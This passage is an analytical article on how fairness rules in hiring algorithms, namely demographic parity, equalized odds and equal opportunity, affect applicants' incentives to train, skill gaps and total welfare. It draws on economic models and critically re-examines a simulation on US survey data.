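The patronizing outcome depends on B being a small minority. If B made up 20% of applicants in the same market, employers would lose less by rejecting some applicants from A with unclear results than by hiring failing applicants from B. They would hire every applicant from B with an unclear result, and 56% of B's next cohort would train. A's skill rate would fall to about 54.5% for one cohort and then recover. Both groups would settle at 56%, and employers would have no reason to change their cutoffs if the rule ended.

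Parity can also close the gap by lowering A's skill rate, as Coate and Loury warn. Suppose the job is worth 0.64 and B makes up 30% of applicants. Without a rule, 51.2% of A and 44.8% of B are skilled. Employers earn little on applicants from A with unclear results and would lose much more on those from B. They comply by no longer accepting applicants from A with unclear results and accepting only a few of those from B. A's skill rate falls to B's level, about 44.8%. B is no better off, while A and the employers are worse off.

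| | Job worth 0.70, B is 5% | Job worth 0.70, B is 20% | Job worth 0.64, B is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's skill rate without the rule | 56% | 56% | 51.2% |
| A's skill rate under parity | 56% | 56% | 44.8% |
| B's skill rate without the rule | 49% | 49% | 44.8% |
| B's skill rate under parity | 44% | 56% | 44.8% |
| Total welfare without the rule | 0.712 | 0.672 | 0.561 |
| Total welfare under parity | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.414 |

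When parity lowers A's skill rate, total welfare drops by about a quarter, even though the skill gap disappears. Repealing the rule would not restore the old level, because a skill rate of 44.8% is a stable equilibrium for both groups. A regulator that looked only at the skill gap would count this as a success and the patronizing outcome, which slightly raises total welfare, as a failure.

A small tolerance in the rule can also change the result. In the main example, with B at 5% of applicants, if the regulator lets B's hiring rate trail A's by one percentage point, employers initially need to hire only 11.3% of failing applicants from B, instead of 13.7%. B then has a slightly stronger incentive to invest in skills than it had before the rule, and its skill rate rises to 49.7%, then 50.4%. Above 50%, employers would accept unclear results from B without any rule, so B's skill rate would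 reach 56% even if the regulator repealed the rule.

The tolerance matters so much because the example lies close to a turning point, and other payoffs would require a different margin. Fang and Moro report a related result from a second 1993 paper by Coate and Loury, in which employers are also prejudiced against the minority. In that setting, gradually rising targets may be more likely to remove disparities than requiring proportional representation immediately.

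### When training costs one group more

Parity works less well if training costs more for B. If B's costs in the main example range evenly from 0 to 1.2, about 41% of B is skilled without a rule and about 29% under strict parity. The rule then forces employers to hire 38% of the applicants from B who fail, and they lose an average of 0.25 per applicant from B. Total welfare falls from 0.708 to 0.696 per applicant, or by 1.6%. The stakes for the employer are the same as in the original example, where parity slightly raised total welfare, so a 20% cost disadvantage is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

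A weaker rule would do better here. If the regulator allowed a hiring gap of 7.5 points, employers could comply by accepting B applicants with unclear results and, in the long run, none who fail. B's skill rate would rise to about 47%. It would fall back if the rule ended, because employers voluntarily accept applicants with unclear results only when the group's skill rate is at least 50%.

But mild pressure can also widen a skill gap. Coate and Loury describe a market in which B has higher training costs and both groups are at their best equilibrium, with hiring cutoffs below the level that best motivates training. A modest requirement to narrow the hiring gap lowers B's cutoff and raises A's, which weakens B's incentive to train and strengthens A's. The skill gap therefore widens while the hiring gap narrows. This happens without any mistaken or self-fulfilling belief about B, and even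 when the sufficient condition for avoiding patronization holds. If both cutoffs started above the level that best motivates training, the same pressure would narrow both gaps.

Coate and Loury generally prefer subsidies for workers who get good jobs, but they think parity may be the only way to make progress if employers hire nobody from group B and nobody in B trains.

### Contests, wages and role models

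In Coate and Loury's model, hiring one worker does not take a job from another. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) studies an employer who can promote only one of two workers, Michael or Wendy. Each decides whether to work hard, which makes high productivity more likely. The employer pays to learn who is more productive. When this information is moderately expensive, there can be an equilibrium in which only Michael works hard and the employer promotes him unless there is good evidence that Wendy is more productive. In the paper's numerical example, the employer promotes Michael 74% of the time when the two are equally productive.

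A quota that gives both workers the same average chance of promotion removes this equilibrium and creates no patronizing one. If the employer still expected Michael to work harder, it could meet the quota only by favoring Wendy when the two were equally productive. Michael would usually be productive, so by becoming productive herself, Wendy would turn a likely defeat into a tie that she would probably win. She would therefore have a stronger reason to work hard than he would, which contradicts the employer's expectation. The proof requires the chances of high productivity with and without hard work to add up to more than one.

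The quota's effect on welfare is less clear. Wendy gains and Michael loses. The employer gains if both work hard afterward and loses if neither does. Only one of the two workers is promoted in any case, so their combined payoff rises if neither works hard and falls if both do. Echenique and Li conclude that less discrimination may raise or lower social welfare, depending on how much weight each party receives.

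Assuming fixed wages may also overstate how much parity helps B. Fang and Moro point out that if pay for each job stays the same, a lower cutoff can only help B's workers. They describe a 2003 model by Moro and Norman in which employers compete on wages. In that model, parity pushes employers to give the demanding job to workers from B who are unlikely to be skilled, and pay at the cutoff reflects their low expected productivity. Workers from B in the simple job receive the same low wage, which is less than they produce. The wider pay difference within B encourages training, but if training increases too little, parity leaves B's workers worse off.

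Supporters of parity also argue that people who get good jobs become role models and encourage others to train. Fang and Moro describe a 2000 model by Chung in which people who see a successful hire learn that the market for skilled workers is better than they thought. They don't learn this if employers made the hire only to satisfy an announced rule. In that model, parity cannot motivate people through information alone, although it might if the jobs required knowledge specific to the group and few of its members had tried to acquire it.

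### Parity only for entry-level jobs

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more favorable result by applying parity only to entry-level jobs. Their model works as follows:

1. People decide how much to invest in education. Investment costs less for those with more ability and for members of groups with a better reputation, which is the share of the group that has recently done well in skilled jobs.
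2. Entry-level employers see how much each applicant has invested and must hire the same share of each group.
3. Workers choose how much effort to make on the job, which affects whether their results are good or bad.
4. They move on to permanent jobs, where employers follow no fairness rule and hire people whose record shows consistent effort.
5. Good results improve the group's reputation and reduce the cost of education for its next cohort.

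Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so equal hiring rates bring equally able people into entry-level jobs. At first, the group with the worse reputation faces a lower investment requirement, and fewer of its entrants are qualified. But more of its members can now build a good record. As they do, the group's reputation improves, education becomes cheaper for its next cohort, and the two groups' requirements converge. Hu and Chen prove that the market reaches a single stable state with equal outcomes. By then employers would hire the groups at equal rates even without the rule.

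A lower requirement does less harm here than in Coate and Loury's model because employers can see investment directly, so people who invest nothing never get an entry-level job. In that model's patronizing equilibrium, employers hire people who have not trained at all, which weakens the reason to train. The favorable result therefore depends on employers being able to tell who has invested, even when the requirement is low.

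It also requires the cost of education to fall as a group's reputation improves. If B's costs were high because of poor schools, and its members' success at work did not improve those schools, this mechanism would not equalize the groups. The proof also assumes that a difference in job results never produces a larger difference in the next cohort's qualifications. Hu and Chen infer this from parity keeping each group's reputation proportional to its results in skilled jobs, but whether it holds also depends on how strongly costs respond to reputation.

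Their claim about welfare is narrower than their claim about equality. If employers still want more skilled workers and the wage is already at its upper limit, the equal outcome makes some people better off and nobody worse off than they would be in the unequal outcomes under color-blind hiring or group-specific cutoffs. Able people from the disadvantaged group then fill permanent jobs that would otherwise stay empty. In the model, the people from the other group who lose entry-level jobs would not have been able enough to win permanent ones. An earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017), claimed the same improvement without the condition on demand and wages.

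This comparison leaves out the entry-level wages that displaced applicants would have earned and any losses before the market settles. If the wage is below its limit, a larger supply of skilled workers lowers it, so workers from the advantaged group who keep their jobs earn less.

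## What does equalized odds do to effort and welfare?

Demographic parity constrains a group's overall hiring rate, which combines the hiring chances of its skilled and unskilled members. Equalized odds constrains those two chances separately, and the difference between them gives applicants a reason to train. Equalized odds is therefore better than parity at equalizing effort between groups. Whether both groups make a lot of effort or very little depends mainly on how well the employer's score distinguishes skilled from unskilled applicants in each group.

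### The error rates an employer can choose

In the example, each way of using the test produces one FPR and one TPR. If the employer hires only applicants who pass, the FPR is 0% and the TPR is 70%. If it also hires those with unclear results, the FPR is 20% and the TPR is 100%. It can reach the pairs in between with a lottery. For example, hiring a random half of the applicants with unclear results produces an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 85%. On a graph with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, these pairs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which starts where the employer hires nobody and ends where it hires everybody. A more accurate test has a higher curve.

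An employer can also end up below its curve by ignoring some of the test results. If it ignores all of them and hires by lottery, the TPR equals the FPR. Hardt and colleagues use the term "derived predictor" for any decision rule that relies only on the score, the applicant's group and chance. They show that such rules can reach every pair of rates between the curve and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

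Equalized odds requires the same pair of true and false positive rates for both groups, so the pair has to lie under both curves. If one group's curve is lower everywhere, it limits the employer's choices for both groups. If the curves cross, the limit at each point is whichever curve is lower there.

Suppose the test were noisier for group B:

| Test result | Skilled applicants from B | Unskilled applicants from B |
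|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 0% |
| Unclear | 60% | 50% |
| Fail | 0% | 50% |

An employer that wants to avoid all unskilled hires can now reach a TPR of 70% in group A but only 40% in group B. To satisfy equalized odds, it has to lower A's TPR to 40%, for example by randomly rejecting three in seven of the applicants from A who pass. The employer knows these applicants are skilled, so it gives up a profit of 1 on each, and it learns nothing new about anyone in B by rejecting them.

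Equal opportunity wastes less information than equalized odds. The employer only has to match true positive rates across groups, so it can keep the lower false positive rate that the better test allows in group A. In Hardt and colleagues' data on American credit scores, which predicted default less well for minority groups, a lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. Those figures don't account for changes in borrowers' behavior.

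The loss can be far larger if the employer cannot see, or may not use, the applicant's group. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, compares two tests with the same average error in a population where the groups are equally large and equally skilled. For example, one test is wrong for 5% of applicants in each group, and the other is always right for one group and wrong for 10% of the other. Without a fairness rule, both lead to wrong decisions in 5% of cases. Equalized odds does not change this for the first test, but it makes the second useless. An employer that sees only the test result must hire applicants with the same result at the same rate, whichever group they are in. It can then equalize error rates across groups only by hiring at the same rate whatever the result, which makes half of its decisions wrong. If it could see the group, it could add errors to the better-measured group's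 results until both groups had a 10% error rate.

### Equal error rates and equal incentives

Komiyama and Shimao prove that the groups have the same skill rate in any equilibrium under equalized odds. The proof takes two lines:

incentive of A = job value × (TPR − FPR) = incentive of B

skill rate of A = share of A with costs up to that incentive = share of B with costs up to that incentive = skill rate of B

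The first line holds because both groups have the same TPR and FPR and value the job equally. The second holds because training costs have the same distribution in both groups. The theorem does not determine whether the common skill rate is high or low.

The first line fails under equal opportunity, as Komiyama and Shimao note, because groups with the same TPR can have different FPRs. With the noisier test for B, an employer under equal opportunity would accept everyone who passes or gets an unclear result. The TPR would be 100% in both groups, but the FPR would be 20% in A and 50% in B. Because unskilled applicants would be more likely to get the job in B than in A, the incentive to train would be 0.56 in A and 0.35 in B, and the skill rates would be 56% and 35%.

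The second line fails if training costs one group more. Suppose the test works equally well for both groups, but training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2 in B and from 0 to 1 in A. Under equalized odds, employers accept passes and unclear results from everyone, so both groups have an incentive of 0.56, and 56% of A trains but only 47% of B. The rule still raises B's skill rate from 41% to 47% and total welfare from 0.708 to 0.717 per applicant, whereas strict demographic parity lowers total welfare to 0.696. But the skill gap does not close, and B would fall back to 41% if the rule ended, because 47% is still below employers' break-even rate.

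Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show more generally that when one group's costs of acquiring skills are higher throughout the distribution, equal error rates produce equal skill rates only if a favorable decision is worth more to that group. In the example above, the job would have to be worth 0.84 to members of B and 0.70 to members of A. An employer could do this by paying a bonus only to B, but that would be unequal pay for the same work. Penn and Patty point out that governments already attach different consequences to the same decision when they scale fines to income or means-test benefits. Differences of this kind are harder to defend in wages.

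They also show that groups with unequal costs can sometimes train at the same rate without unequal rewards. If B has more people with very low costs and more with very high costs, there may be an incentive at which the same share of each group trains. A designer who could choose the error rates and the common reward could aim for that incentive, but a profit-maximizing employer would reach it only by accident.

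### When the test works equally well for both groups

With the original test and equal training costs, both groups have the same curve, so equalized odds and equal opportunity each amount to a single cutoff. Employers choose this cutoff based on the average skill rate of all applicants, which before the rule is 0.95 × 56% + 0.05 × 49%, or 55.7%. This is above the break-even rate of 50%, so employers accept applicants with unclear results from both groups.

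Employers lose 0.006 per applicant from B by accepting unclear results in the first cohort. But members of B now have an incentive of 0.56 to train, and 56% of the next cohort does. From then on, employers would accept unclear results from B even without a rule.

| | No rule | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's skill rate | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| B's skill rate | 49% | 44% | 56% |
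| A's hiring rate | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| B's hiring rate | 34.3% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Total welfare per applicant | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.725 |

No one in group A is worse off, workers in B gain, and employers' average profit rises from 0.424 to 0.428 per applicant. Under parity, the outcome with 56% of each group skilled was unstable because any doubt about B's skill started a decline. Under equalized odds, such a doubt has almost no effect. If employers wrongly believed that only 40% of B was skilled, they would still estimate that 55.2% of all applicants were skilled, and they would keep the lenient cutoff.

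In a second stable equilibrium, employers hire only those who pass, 49% of each group trains, and total welfare is 0.463. The market reaches it if employers initially believe that fewer than 50% of all applicants are skilled. With A at 56% and B at 49%, this happens only if B makes up more than six-sevenths of applicants, and the rule then lowers A's rate to 49%. It also happens if both groups start at 49%, so equalized odds ends a difference between groups but cannot move them out of a bad equilibrium they share.

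Komiyama and Shimao believe that equalized odds could raise total welfare only in very unusual cases. In their simulation, which the next section covers, they report the best equilibrium for each rule. In the example, the best equilibrium without a rule already has both groups at 56%, so equalized odds cannot improve on it. The rule raises welfare here only because B starts at the lower equilibrium. How we judge equalized odds therefore depends on whether we compare it with the best unregulated market or with one in which a group is stuck at a lower equilibrium.

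Equalized odds would have almost no downside if the test were highly accurate. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* proves that if one decision rule can correctly identify every skilled and unskilled applicant in all groups, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone trains. In that equilibrium, every group reaches its highest possible skill rate, which would be 70% in the example, and an employer that maximized profit would satisfy equalized odds without trying to.

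### When the test is noisier for one group

This example returns to the noisier test for B, with the same training costs in both groups. With no rule, employers hire members of B only if they pass. That gives B an incentive of 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.28, so 28% train, compared with 56% of A, as before. B has no better equilibrium. Even if employers accepted unclear results, the incentive would be only 0.35, so 35% would train, and employers would need about 56% to be skilled to break even on those hires.

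Equalized odds restricts employers to B's curve. They can hire either 40% of skilled applicants and no unskilled ones, or every skilled applicant and half of the unskilled ones. The average skill rate starts at 54.6%, just below what the second option requires, so employers choose the first. The incentive is then 0.28 for everyone, and A's skill rate falls to 28%. Even if employers had begun with the second option, only 35% of the next cohort would have trained, and employers would have switched to the first.

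| | No rule | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's skill rate | 56% | 56% | 56% | 28% |
| B's skill rate | 28% | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| A's hiring rate | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| B's hiring rate | 11.2% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 11.2% |
| Total welfare per applicant | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.151 |

Equalized odds is the only rule in the table that closes the skill gap, and it cuts total welfare by 78%. Most of that loss occurs because employers can no longer use some of their information. If A's skill rate had stayed at 56%, total welfare would still have dropped to 0.220. The decline in A's effort lowers it further, to 0.151.

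The other two rules do better because they let employers keep using A's test fully. They also encourage training in B, since here the lenient cutoff gives B a stronger incentive to train than the strict one. When the test was accurate, parity discouraged training in B because employers had to hire people who had failed the test.

Unlike parity, equalized odds benefits nobody in this case. The average gain after training costs falls from 0.297 to 0.039 for workers in A and stays at 0.039 for workers in B, while employers earn less. Total welfare therefore falls whatever weight a regulator gives to each party. With unlimited jobs, none of the jobs that A loses go to B.

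*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls such outcomes leveling down, meaning equality achieved by making the better-off group worse off, and argues that enforcing group fairness by default has led to avoidable harm. A familiar form of this objection in moral philosophy is that someone who judges justice by equality alone would have to prefer a society where everyone is equally badly off to one where everyone is better off to different degrees. In reply, the philosopher Brown has asked critics to explain what they mean by calling one thing better than another in some respect. A defender of equality could also hold that equal skill rates have some value in themselves. In the example, that value would have to outweigh the loss of nearly four-fifths of total welfare, and B would get nothing else from the change.

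A difference in accuracy can do serious damage even if it is small. Suppose skilled applicants from B get the same results as those from A, and unskilled ones get an unclear result slightly more often than the 20% in group A:

| Unskilled applicants from B with unclear results | 20% | 22% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's skill rate without a rule | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| B's skill rate without a rule | 49% | 49% | 49% |
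| Both groups' skill rate under equalized odds | 56% | 54.6% | 49% |
| Total welfare without a rule | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Total welfare under equalized odds | 0.725 | 0.699 | 0.463 |

At 22%, workers in both groups gain, with those in B gaining by far the most, but employers lose more than workers gain. Employers' average profit falls from 0.424 to 0.396 per applicant because fewer applicants are skilled and more of the unskilled ones are hired. At 24%, too few people invest in skills under the lenient cutoff to make it profitable, so employers return to hiring only those who pass. A then falls to B's level and B gains nothing. Employers switch at about 23%, though the exact point depends on the payoffs, and the drop is sudden because the test has only three results. A regulator that knew only that the test was "almost as accurate" for B could not predict whether the rule would raise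 welfare or lower it by a third.

Unequal accuracy is common in practice. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues tested several algorithms on 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. The most accurate one predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women.

### Does the rule lead employers to improve the test?

The fall to 28% assumes that employers keep using the poor test for B. Hardt and colleagues expect equalized odds to make employers replace it. Without the rule, better predictions for a small group would improve only a small share of an employer's decisions. Under equalized odds, the employer's loss from neglecting that group is no longer proportional to the group's size.

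Employers can improve the prediction by testing some people more often. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studies employers that can give each applicant several tests. If one group's tests are noisier and everyone takes the same number of tests with the same cutoff, employers hire more unskilled applicants and reject more skilled ones from that group. Extra tests can make up for the noise. When skill and test errors follow bell curves, the number of tests has to rise in proportion to the variance of the errors, so a group with twice the variance needs twice as many tests. Members of that group then bear the burden of the extra tests, and the employer has to pay for them.

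In the example, three noisy tests for B are more accurate than A's single test if their errors are independent. A skilled applicant from B passes at least one of the three 78.4% of the time, and an unskilled one gets three unclear results only 12.5% of the time. If employers introduce the two extra tests together with equalized odds, both groups settle at 56%, and total welfare is 0.725 minus the cost of testing.

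The rule makes these tests far more valuable to employers. Without the rule, they would add about 0.11 in profit per applicant from B at the initial skill rates. Under equalized odds, they are worth about 3.8 per applicant from B because they let an employer fully use A's test again. If the price is between those amounts, employers buy the tests only because of the rule. Total welfare is then higher than in the original market if the two tests cost less than about 0.57 per applicant from B. If they cost between 0.57 and 3.8, employers still buy them, but total welfare is lower than in the original market.

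The outcome also depends on when employers add the tests. If they add them only after both groups have fallen to 28%, employers are still too pessimistic at first to accept unclear results. Both groups rise to 49% and stay there, and total welfare is 0.463 before subtracting the cost of the tests.

Fu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about investment. In their model, an employer faces a regular group and a protected group, and it chooses how much to spend on accuracy:

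1. With no spending, good and bad candidates have the same range of scores.
2. As spending increases, the scores of good and bad candidates separate, but more slowly in the protected group.
3. The employer chooses its spending and its cutoffs together to maximize profit.

They compare equal opportunity with a single cutoff for both groups, which they say American law currently requires. Under equal opportunity, the employer spends less on accuracy. Better predictions normally let it lower its cutoffs and hire more good candidates. But to keep the true positive rates equal, it has to lower the protected group's cutoff by more, which adds bad candidates and reduces its gain from accuracy.

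The employer's profit falls, and it hires fewer good candidates from the regular group. The protected group benefits from its lower cutoff but suffers from the less accurate predictions. If the expected loss from its bad candidates is large enough compared with the expected profit from its good ones, the harm outweighs the benefit and fewer of its good candidates get the job, so everyone is worse off. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats this finding in its literature review but doesn't mention that the comparison is with a single cutoff. The result could be different in a market where employers may set separate cutoffs from the start.

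Fu and colleagues say that their conclusion extends to other rules that lower the protected group's cutoff, including equalized odds. The case they analyze in most detail does not show this, because the employer hires some bad candidates from the protected group and none from the regular group, so the false positive rates differ and equalized odds is violated. Their formulas support the claim for riskier markets, where an employer under equal opportunity hires no bad candidates from either group and so also satisfies equalized odds. Spending on accuracy then earns the return it would earn if everyone were as hard to predict as the protected group. That return is lower than under a single cutoff, so the employer spends less.

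The disagreement with Hardt and colleagues arises mainly because a single level of spending improves predictions for both groups in this model. The employer cannot collect better data only on the protected group, as Hardt and colleagues have in mind. When it can, as with the extra tests for B, equalized odds strongly rewards it for doing so. The rule also removes any reason to improve predictions for the group that is already easier to predict. An employer that could not afford a better test for B could even replace A's test with the noisier one at no loss, since it could not use the extra accuracy.

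Fu and colleagues also consider whether employers would learn more about the protected group by hiring more of its members. They add a second period in which predictions improve with the number of people hired in the first period. In this model, a rule that favors the protected group still reduces spending in both periods.

Their main model holds the share of good candidates fixed. In an extension, they assume that equal opportunity raises the protected group's share to that of the regular group, citing work by Komiyama and Shimao on incentives. The employer still spends less on accuracy than under a single cutoff, partly because it has less reason to screen carefully when fewer candidates are bad. But equal opportunity does not guarantee equal skill rates, and the extension leaves out the effect of accuracy on applicants. If the employer spends less and its predictions get worse, TPR minus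 FPR can shrink, which weakens the incentive to train.

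## What did a simulation on US survey data find?

The welfare figures so far come from tests with invented error rates. Komiyama and Shimao instead measured how well a score separates skilled from unskilled people in a national survey, then computed the equilibrium under each rule. Equalized odds closed the skill gap but cut total welfare by about 40%. Demographic parity widened the gap and raised total welfare by 3%. Checking the numbers supports the loss under equalized odds fairly well, but does not support the gain under demographic parity.

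### From survey records to a labor market

The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows young people's work and other life events. The sample has 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents (28% Black). In the simulation, a person counts as skilled if their grade point average (GPA) is at least 3.0, and an imaginary company decides whom to hire without seeing anyone's grades.

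The company's score predicts this from information collected in 1997, when the respondents were teenagers. The information covers their school records, where they lived, their attitudes, and volunteering and bad behavior by them and their friends. Komiyama and Shimao fitted the prediction on two thirds of the sample with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. They measured its accuracy on the rest.

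They took the payoffs from average incomes in 2015, which were $53,097 for people with a high GPA, $40,604 for people with a low one and $46,640 for everyone together. In effect, the company pays each hire $46,640, a skilled worker produces $53,097 and an unskilled one $40,604, and anyone who doesn't get the job earns $40,604 elsewhere. This gives three numbers:

- a skilled hire earns the employer $6,457;
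- an unskilled hire loses it $6,036;
- the job is worth $6,036 to the worker.

Without a rule, the employer hires anyone whose chance of being skilled is at least 48.3%.

Training costs range evenly from zero to the strongest incentive that any cutoff could give either group. The skill rate therefore depends only on the accuracy of the score at the employer's cutoff:

skill rate = (TPR − FPR) / (largest TPR − FPR that any cutoff gives in either group)

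The value of the job cancels out of the formula because it raises the incentive and the range of costs in the same proportion. The formula also does not include the share of respondents who really had a GPA of 3.0.

Komiyama and Shimao justify the upper limit on training costs by noting that people with higher costs would never train. But those people would still apply, and the employer would have to tell them apart from skilled applicants. Leaving them out raises the skill rate, which would reach 100% in the better-predicted group at the cutoff that gives that group the strongest incentive to train. In the running example, the same choice would limit costs to 0.56. At least 87.5% of each group would then train even under the strict cutoff, so employers would accept unclear results, everyone would train, and the self-fulfilling gap between the groups would disappear.

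### The results

All amounts are dollars per applicant. Komiyama and Shimao report the first three rows. The applicants' gain after training costs is total welfare minus employers' profit. The last three rows compare each rule with the no-rule market.

| | No rule | Color-blind | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap (points) | 9.8 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 2,338.6 | 2,304.7 | 2,411.2 | 1,412.2 |
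| Employers' profit | 1,614.3 | 1,596.9 | 1,564.8 | 1,004.3 |
| Applicants' gain | 724.3 | 707.8 | 846.4 | 407.9 |
| Change in total welfare | | −1.4% | +3.1% | −39.6% |
| Change in employers' profit | | −1.1% | −3.1% | −37.8% |
| Change in applicants' gain | | −2.3% | +16.9% | −43.7% |

The paper's introduction says all three rules tend to reduce social welfare, but the table shows parity increasing it. The paper calls this increase "somewhat surprising" in its discussion of the results and explains it in an appendix.

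When a market has several equilibria, Komiyama and Shimao report the best one. Without a fairness rule, this puts each group at its own highest skill rate. Because both groups also have the same training costs, the 9.8-point gap must come from the score, which predicts GPA better for white respondents than for Black ones. The simulation therefore does not address Coate and Loury's worry that low expectations can keep a group at its lower equilibrium.

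### Why equalized odds costs so much

The mechanism is the same as in the running example with a noisier test for group B. The employer gives up its extra accuracy for white applicants, who then have less reason to train. Given the simulation's training costs, a 20% fall in TPR minus FPR cuts the skill rate by 20%.

If the score is less accurate for Black applicants at every cutoff, the best equilibrium for both groups is the one Black applicants would have reached without a rule.

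The table does not separate the groups, but under this assumption the employer's profit per Black applicant would be $1,004 with or without equalized odds. Profit per white applicant would have to be about $1,850 without the rule for the average to be $1,614, and would fall to $1,004 with it.

These results are for the best equilibrium. If Black applicants started at a lower one, equalized odds could help them. But even if the employer earned nothing from Black applicants without the rule, it would still lose about a quarter of its profit under equalized odds, instead of 38%. Its profit from white applicants alone would average $1,335 across all applicants without the rule, compared with a total of $1,004 with it.

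Hardt and colleagues found the reverse ranking by profit in credit scores, where equalized odds earned a lender more than demographic parity. Parity reduces profit little in the simulation, probably because the groups' skill rates are only about 10 points apart, so the employer does not have to move its cutoffs far. Equalized odds also reduces profit more when people can change their effort in response. Komiyama and Shimao do not report the loss with skill rates held fixed, so it is unclear how much of the 38% comes from lost effort.

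### Why parity appears to raise welfare

Komiyama and Shimao attribute the gain to white applicants' effort. Without a fairness rule, the cutoff for white applicants is below the level that best motivates training. Demographic parity raises that cutoff and lowers the one for Black applicants, so more white applicants train. They argue that if the minority is very small, the added productivity can outweigh the employer's loss from hiring less productive people from the minority.

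The wider skill gap fits both the first part of this account and Coate and Loury's case in which mild pressure to equalize hiring widens the gap.

The second part is less convincing, mainly because employers' profit falls by $49.5 per applicant, so whatever they gain from white applicants' extra training does not cover their losses. Black respondents are also 28% of the sample, which is not a very small minority. A tiny minority would not clearly help either, since the employer could then comply while barely changing the cutoff for the majority, which would add very little effort.

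All of the net gain comes from applicants, whose average welfare rises by $122.1. White applicants cannot account for this rise because a stricter cutoff lowers their chance of getting the job whether or not they train, a fact Komiyama and Shimao use in a proof. Black applicants must therefore gain at least $439 each on average, which is $122.1 divided by their share of the sample. If the table is right, total welfare rises because a lower cutoff gives more Black applicants a job, and white applicants' effort only limits the cost to employers.

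The payoffs also favor a rule that lowers cutoffs. The simulation uses the same income gap, $6,036, for the employer's loss from an unskilled hire and the worker's gain, so such hires have no effect on total welfare. An unskilled hire who damaged equipment or drove away customers would cost the employer more than that.

Komiyama and Shimao write that their results are not very sensitive to these settings as long as there are multiple equilibria, but they give no figures for other settings. A simple check suggests that the result for parity is sensitive to them. If the employer's gain and loss per hire both grew by the same factor, nobody's behavior would change, as in the running example, but the employer's loss from parity would grow by that factor while applicants' gain stayed at $122.1. Parity would lower total welfare once the factor reached about 2.5. Equalized odds lowers total welfare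 whatever the factor, because both the employer and applicants lose.

### An error in applicants' welfare

The printed formula for applicants' welfare adds the cost of training instead of subtracting it. It also uses the sum of the costs where it should use their average, so its units are wrong. If Komiyama and Shimao only mistyped the formula, the table could still be correct. One can test this with the table's profit figures.

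1. A skilled hire earns the employer $6,457, and unskilled hires only lose it money. To make $1,614.3 per applicant without a rule, the employer must hire skilled people equal to at least 25% of all applicants.
2. Each of those jobs is worth $6,036 to the worker, or at least $1,509 when averaged over all applicants.
3. Applicants' welfare in the table is only $724.3. The table therefore cannot come from adding training costs to the value of the jobs.
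4. Subtracting the costs does not produce the figure either. Costs are spread evenly from zero, so people who train pay on average half the incentive to invest. Total training costs are then at most half the value of the jobs that skilled people get, which leaves applicants with at least $754.5.

Any unskilled hires would raise this minimum, so the true discrepancy is probably larger than $30. The same test gives these results for all four columns:

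| | No rule | Color-blind | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' gain implied by the table | 724.3 | 707.8 | 846.4 | 407.9 |
| Lowest gain consistent with the profit | 754.5 | 746.4 | 731.4 | 469.4 |

Only the parity figure is high enough to be possible. Either the payoffs in the simulation differed from those in the text, or the authors calculated applicants' welfare in a way the paper does not describe. They found equilibria by dividing the score into steps and looking for where the two response curves crossed, and this approximation might explain part of the difference.

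This matters more for parity than for equalized odds. The reported rise of $72.6 in total welfare under parity would disappear if the applicants' true gain were about 60% smaller than the reported $122.1, and the baseline for that gain is one of the figures that fail the test. Under equalized odds, employers lose $610 per applicant, so total welfare could rise only if applicants gained more than that. There is no reason to expect such a gain, because the rule makes the score less accurate and leaves fewer people skilled.

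### Small samples and assumed behavior

Komiyama and Shimao report a single split of the data into training and test sets, with no error bars. If the split kept the racial balance, the test set contained about 260 Black respondents. If half of them had a high GPA, the TPR at any cutoff was estimated from about 130 people, and sampling error alone could move it by up to 9 points in either direction. The formula for the skill rate magnifies the error. For example, if the largest difference between TPR and FPR were 0.4, an error of 4 points in that difference would change the skill rate by 10 points.

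All four columns use the same estimated error rates, so some of this error cancels when comparing rules. But without repeated splits, one can't tell whether the changes in the skill gap from 9.8 points to 8.8 or 12.8 are real. The paper's theorem guarantees the zero gap under equalized odds for any data, so that result doesn't depend on the split.

The survey did not record how anyone responded to a fairness rule. Each respondent has one GPA, earned without any of these rules in place, so the change in effort comes from the model. The model assumes that if a person decides to train, their score is drawn from the scores of people who already had good grades.

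That is doubtful for this score. A teenager who starts studying harder may improve their school record, but they still live in the same place and may have the same friends. If good grades and a favorable score both come partly from a person's background, the difference between TPR and FPR overstates how much one person's effort raises their chance of getting the job. The incentive to train would then be weaker under every rule than it is in the simulation. Coate and Loury avoid this problem by assuming that becoming skilled directly improves a worker's test result.

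The simulation also holds the score's accuracy fixed. Employers could recover much of the 40% loss if they responded to equalized odds by collecting better data on Black applicants. Hardt and colleagues would expect that response, but Fu and colleagues would not.

### Later studies

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the simulation or run a later study that compares the two rules using payoffs taken from data and applicants who choose whether to train.

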